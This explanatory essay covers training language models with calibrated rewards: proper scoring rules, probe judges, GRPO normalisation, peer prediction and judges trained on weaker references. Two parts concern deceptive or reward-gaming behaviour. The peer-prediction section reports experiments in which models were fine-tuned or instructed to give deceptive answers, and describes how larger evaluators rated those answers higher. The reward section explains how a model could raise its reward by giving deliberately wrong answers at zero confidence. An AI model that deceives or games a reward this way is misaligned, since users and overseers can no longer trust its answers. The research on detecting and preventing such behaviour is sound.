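The probes had the advantage of learning from roughly 15,000 labelled verdicts on the science questions, while the other two methods used none. But fine-tuning the 1.7B model itself on the science labels raised the score of its written verdicts only to 0.708. The small model apparently contains information about the criteria that its written verdicts don't reflect.

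These figures measure correct verdicts and don't show whether the probabilities are calibrated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared the calibration of two ways of getting probabilities from the same 27-billion-parameter model, which judged whether answers to maths problems were correct. One used the model's next-word probabilities and the other used a specially trained output layer. They adjusted both with the same labelled examples. The calibration error was 0.141 for the next-word probabilities and 0.074 for the output layer. Both authors work for the company that built the output layer, so an independent test would be useful.

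### A proper score in the reward

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a lucky guess as much credit as knowledge. Damani and colleagues have the model state an answer and a confidence q, and use the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

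If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the quadratic term. With the quadratic term alone, a model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the quadratic term with the logarithmic score brings this problem back. An honest answer with probability p = 0.5 of being correct has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper rule works if the reward for correctness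 is large enough.

An evaluator that only reports the probability that the base case is flawed can't change whether it is flawed, so any strictly proper rule works without the extra term.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table also includes a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The last column shows averages over six other question sets.

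| Training | Accuracy | Average squared error of confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed certainty would get the 0.37 shown in both error columns. RLCR removes this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have a squared error of 0.235, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the improvement therefore comes from lowering confidence overall, and much less from telling right answers from wrong ones.

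On mathematics problems, RLCR reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier also reached 0.10 and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it requires running two large models.

Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty isn't enough to produce these gains. On HotpotQA, that instruction lowered the calibration error of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even when told not to reason about its uncertainty.

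The training algorithm can still undo the incentive. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples several outputs for the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The original version also divides each output's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model can't tell the 100 proofs apart and, for each one, tries reporting probabilities of 0.15 and 0.25 that the base case is flawed. The 0.25 report scores higher by 0.16 when the base case is flawed, and the 0.15 report scores higher by 0.04 when it is sound. Without the division, these differences cancel over 20 flawed and 80 sound base cases, and the reports stay around 0.2 as they should. The division makes the two differences the same size, so the 80 sound cases outweigh the 20 flawed ones and training pushes the reports below 0.2.

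Dividing by the standard deviation gives every proof the same influence. Eighty proofs then push the report down and 20 push it up, so it drifts towards 0. This happens because the standard deviation depends on whether the base case is flawed; dividing all scores by one fixed number would be harmless. Agnihotri and Kapoor leave the division out.

### Model judges with a list of criteria

Many developers now train models on tasks without a single right answer by having another model judge each response against a list of criteria. The reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. Xie and colleagues trained a model this way on science questions, using their 1.7B probe as the judge. The trained model's score on the criteria rose from 0.232 to 0.643, compared with 0.594 when the judge was an 8B model that wrote out its verdicts. The 8B judge also took 10.7 times as long.

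How closely such judges match people is less clear. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on the general tasks by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, after weighting the criteria by importance. The disagreements were mostly about completeness, specificity and clarity. Since the 1.7B probe matches GPT-4o on 87.5% of these criteria, its agreement with people could be from about 78% to 97%, depending on how many of GPT-4o's errors it shares. Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's skill, since a judge that called every base case sound would be right 80% of the time.

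According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant method for training AI judges gives a reward of 1 if the judge picks whichever of two responses matches the reference label, and 0 otherwise. The judge therefore learns to pick the more likely verdict but not to report how likely it is.

Xie and colleagues' probe is trained with a proper rule, the logarithmic score on each criterion separately. They also fine-tuned models to write out the verdicts for a whole list. Standard fine-tuning gives each word a logarithmic score, given the words before it, and these scores add up to the logarithm of the probability of the entire list. In principle, this is a strictly proper rule for the joint distribution, and it doesn't require writing down a probability for every combination of verdicts. But Xie and colleagues asked about the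 criteria one at a time and measured mainly accuracy. For the 1.7B model's next-word probabilities, fine-tuning helped on the science questions (from 0.449 to 0.520) and hurt on the general tasks (from 0.766 to 0.713).

No study seems to have trained a judge by reinforcement learning with a proper score on several criteria at once and then checked its calibration on each. RLCR comes close, but it scores a single confidence level for each answer, and the model is judging its own answers.

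Other work uses judges' uncertainty without training them to report it honestly. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model using scores from several judges as the reward. A plain average was no better than the best single judge. They got better results than with any single judge when they gave more weight to confident judges and dropped responses on which the judges strongly disagreed, both on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and on a set of hard science questions. Judges' confidence may therefore be useful in a reward even if it isn't calibrated.

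*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that having the judge give finer ratings often improved the trained model without consistently making the judgements more accurate. One likely reason is that when every sampled response gets the same coarse rating, the training algorithm has no basis for favouring the better ones.

### Models that score one another

When there is no reference, developers can try peer prediction. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer the same question and use GEM's formula to score each answer by how much it helps predict another model's answer. A separate model, the *expert*, supplies the probabilities for the formula. It can be much weaker than the models it scores because it only has to predict text.

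To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, with one copy told to deceive. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. They trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 pairs of these answers to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on direct quality judgements from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

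The same training had little effect on models that hadn't been made deceptive. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can repair induced deception, but it is much weaker evidence that peer prediction makes an ordinary model more accurate.

Larger experts made the scores worse. The next table gives the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for experts and judges of different sizes. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but the sign still shows whether correct answers tended to score higher.

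| Size of expert or judge | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct judgement | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With a 7B expert, wrong answers scored higher on average. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out the answer alone and so gains little from reading another model's answer. That would explain scores unrelated to correctness, but not higher scores for wrong answers. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth.

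The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. When at least two models in a group of four were deceptive, a 7B expert gave the deceptive answers higher scores. A 360M expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for a different purpose. Three small models answer a maths problem in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's. Each earlier response gets a value r, the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the group's answer. The model that wrote the response then trains on it with weight 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). A response that makes the group's answer about 20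 times more likely gets a weight of 0.27, and one that makes it about 20 times less likely gets 0.73.

Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. The models trained on the same problems used to test them, but without labels, and the gains levelled off after a few rounds. The advantage over ordinary training on a model's own answers ranged from 0.2 to 7 points, and several of the differences were within one standard deviation.

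Peer prediction probably doesn't explain these gains. Feng and colleagues say that the weights correct misaligned responses more strongly, but the training step as printed makes a model's own response more likely. Training would then most strongly reinforce the responses that agree least with the group. The last model in the order trains on the group's answer at full weight, and the order changes between rounds, which could account for much of the improvement. A baseline with equal weights and everything else unchanged would test this, but they don't report one.

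The group's answer also isn't independent evidence. The last model has read the earlier responses, so one of them can predict the group's answer well simply because it persuaded that model.

### When models make the same mistakes

Peer prediction works best when evaluators make independent mistakes, but models trained on similar data often make correlated ones. The three strong models that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Correlated mistakes make a majority vote less reliable, and in training they can also penalise a model for improving.

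Suppose half of the flawed base cases are obvious and half are subtle, and two models catch every obvious flaw, miss every subtle one and raise no false alarms. Each model reports a flaw in 10% of proofs and gets a corrected agreement score of 0.18. If one model learns to catch the subtle flaws too, the two agree on 90% of proofs instead of all of them. They would agree on 74% of unrelated pairs, so the better model's score falls to 0.16.

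If both evaluators caught every flaw, each would score 0.32, but gradual training may never get them there. Even if both improve at the same rate and detect flaws independently, their scores fall until each catches about one subtle flaw in nine. Their scores exceed the original 0.18 only when each catches more than two in nine.

Free text could lessen this problem, because a model can write that the base case has a flaw most readers would miss. The expert would then have to use that remark correctly when predicting the other answer, which would be hard for a 135M model.

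Mixing models from different companies helps only if the models make different mistakes. Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with models from three families, and separately with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. In both cases, weak experts still separated the honest answers from the deceptive ones. But detecting deception is easier than detecting a shared mistake. Honest models that share a misconception all give the same wrong answer, and each one's answer makes the others' easier to predict.

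### A judge trained on a weaker reference

A judge trained with a proper score learns to predict its reference verdicts. For example, Xie and colleagues' probe learns the probability that GPT-4o would mark a criterion as met, and they describe GPT-4o's verdicts as a practical target rather than the truth.

If the reference's mistakes are random, the trained judge can become more accurate than its reference. Suppose a teaching assistant misses 30% of flawed base cases and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, in no pattern that the judge could learn. A judge that can recognise every flaw gets its best expected score by reporting 0.7 for flawed base cases and 0.1 for sound ones. An instructor who treats every report above 0.4 as "flawed" would then classify every base case correctly.

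If the assistant instead catches subtle flaws only 10% of the time, the best report is 0.1 both for a subtle flaw and for a sound base case. Early in training, the model might still report subtle flaws because they resemble obvious ones. Further training on the assistant's labels removes those reports, so more data makes the model worse at judging proofs with subtle flaws.

Calibrating the judge afterwards doesn't restore the difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 trusted labels were enough to calibrate their judge, but calibration replaces each reported number with another, so the subtle flaws and the sound base cases would still share one number. An expert who reviewed the cases where the judge and the assistant disagree would also miss these flaws, because the two now agree on them. The expert has to check a random sample of proofs instead, and the judge then needs further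 training on the subtle flaws that turn up.
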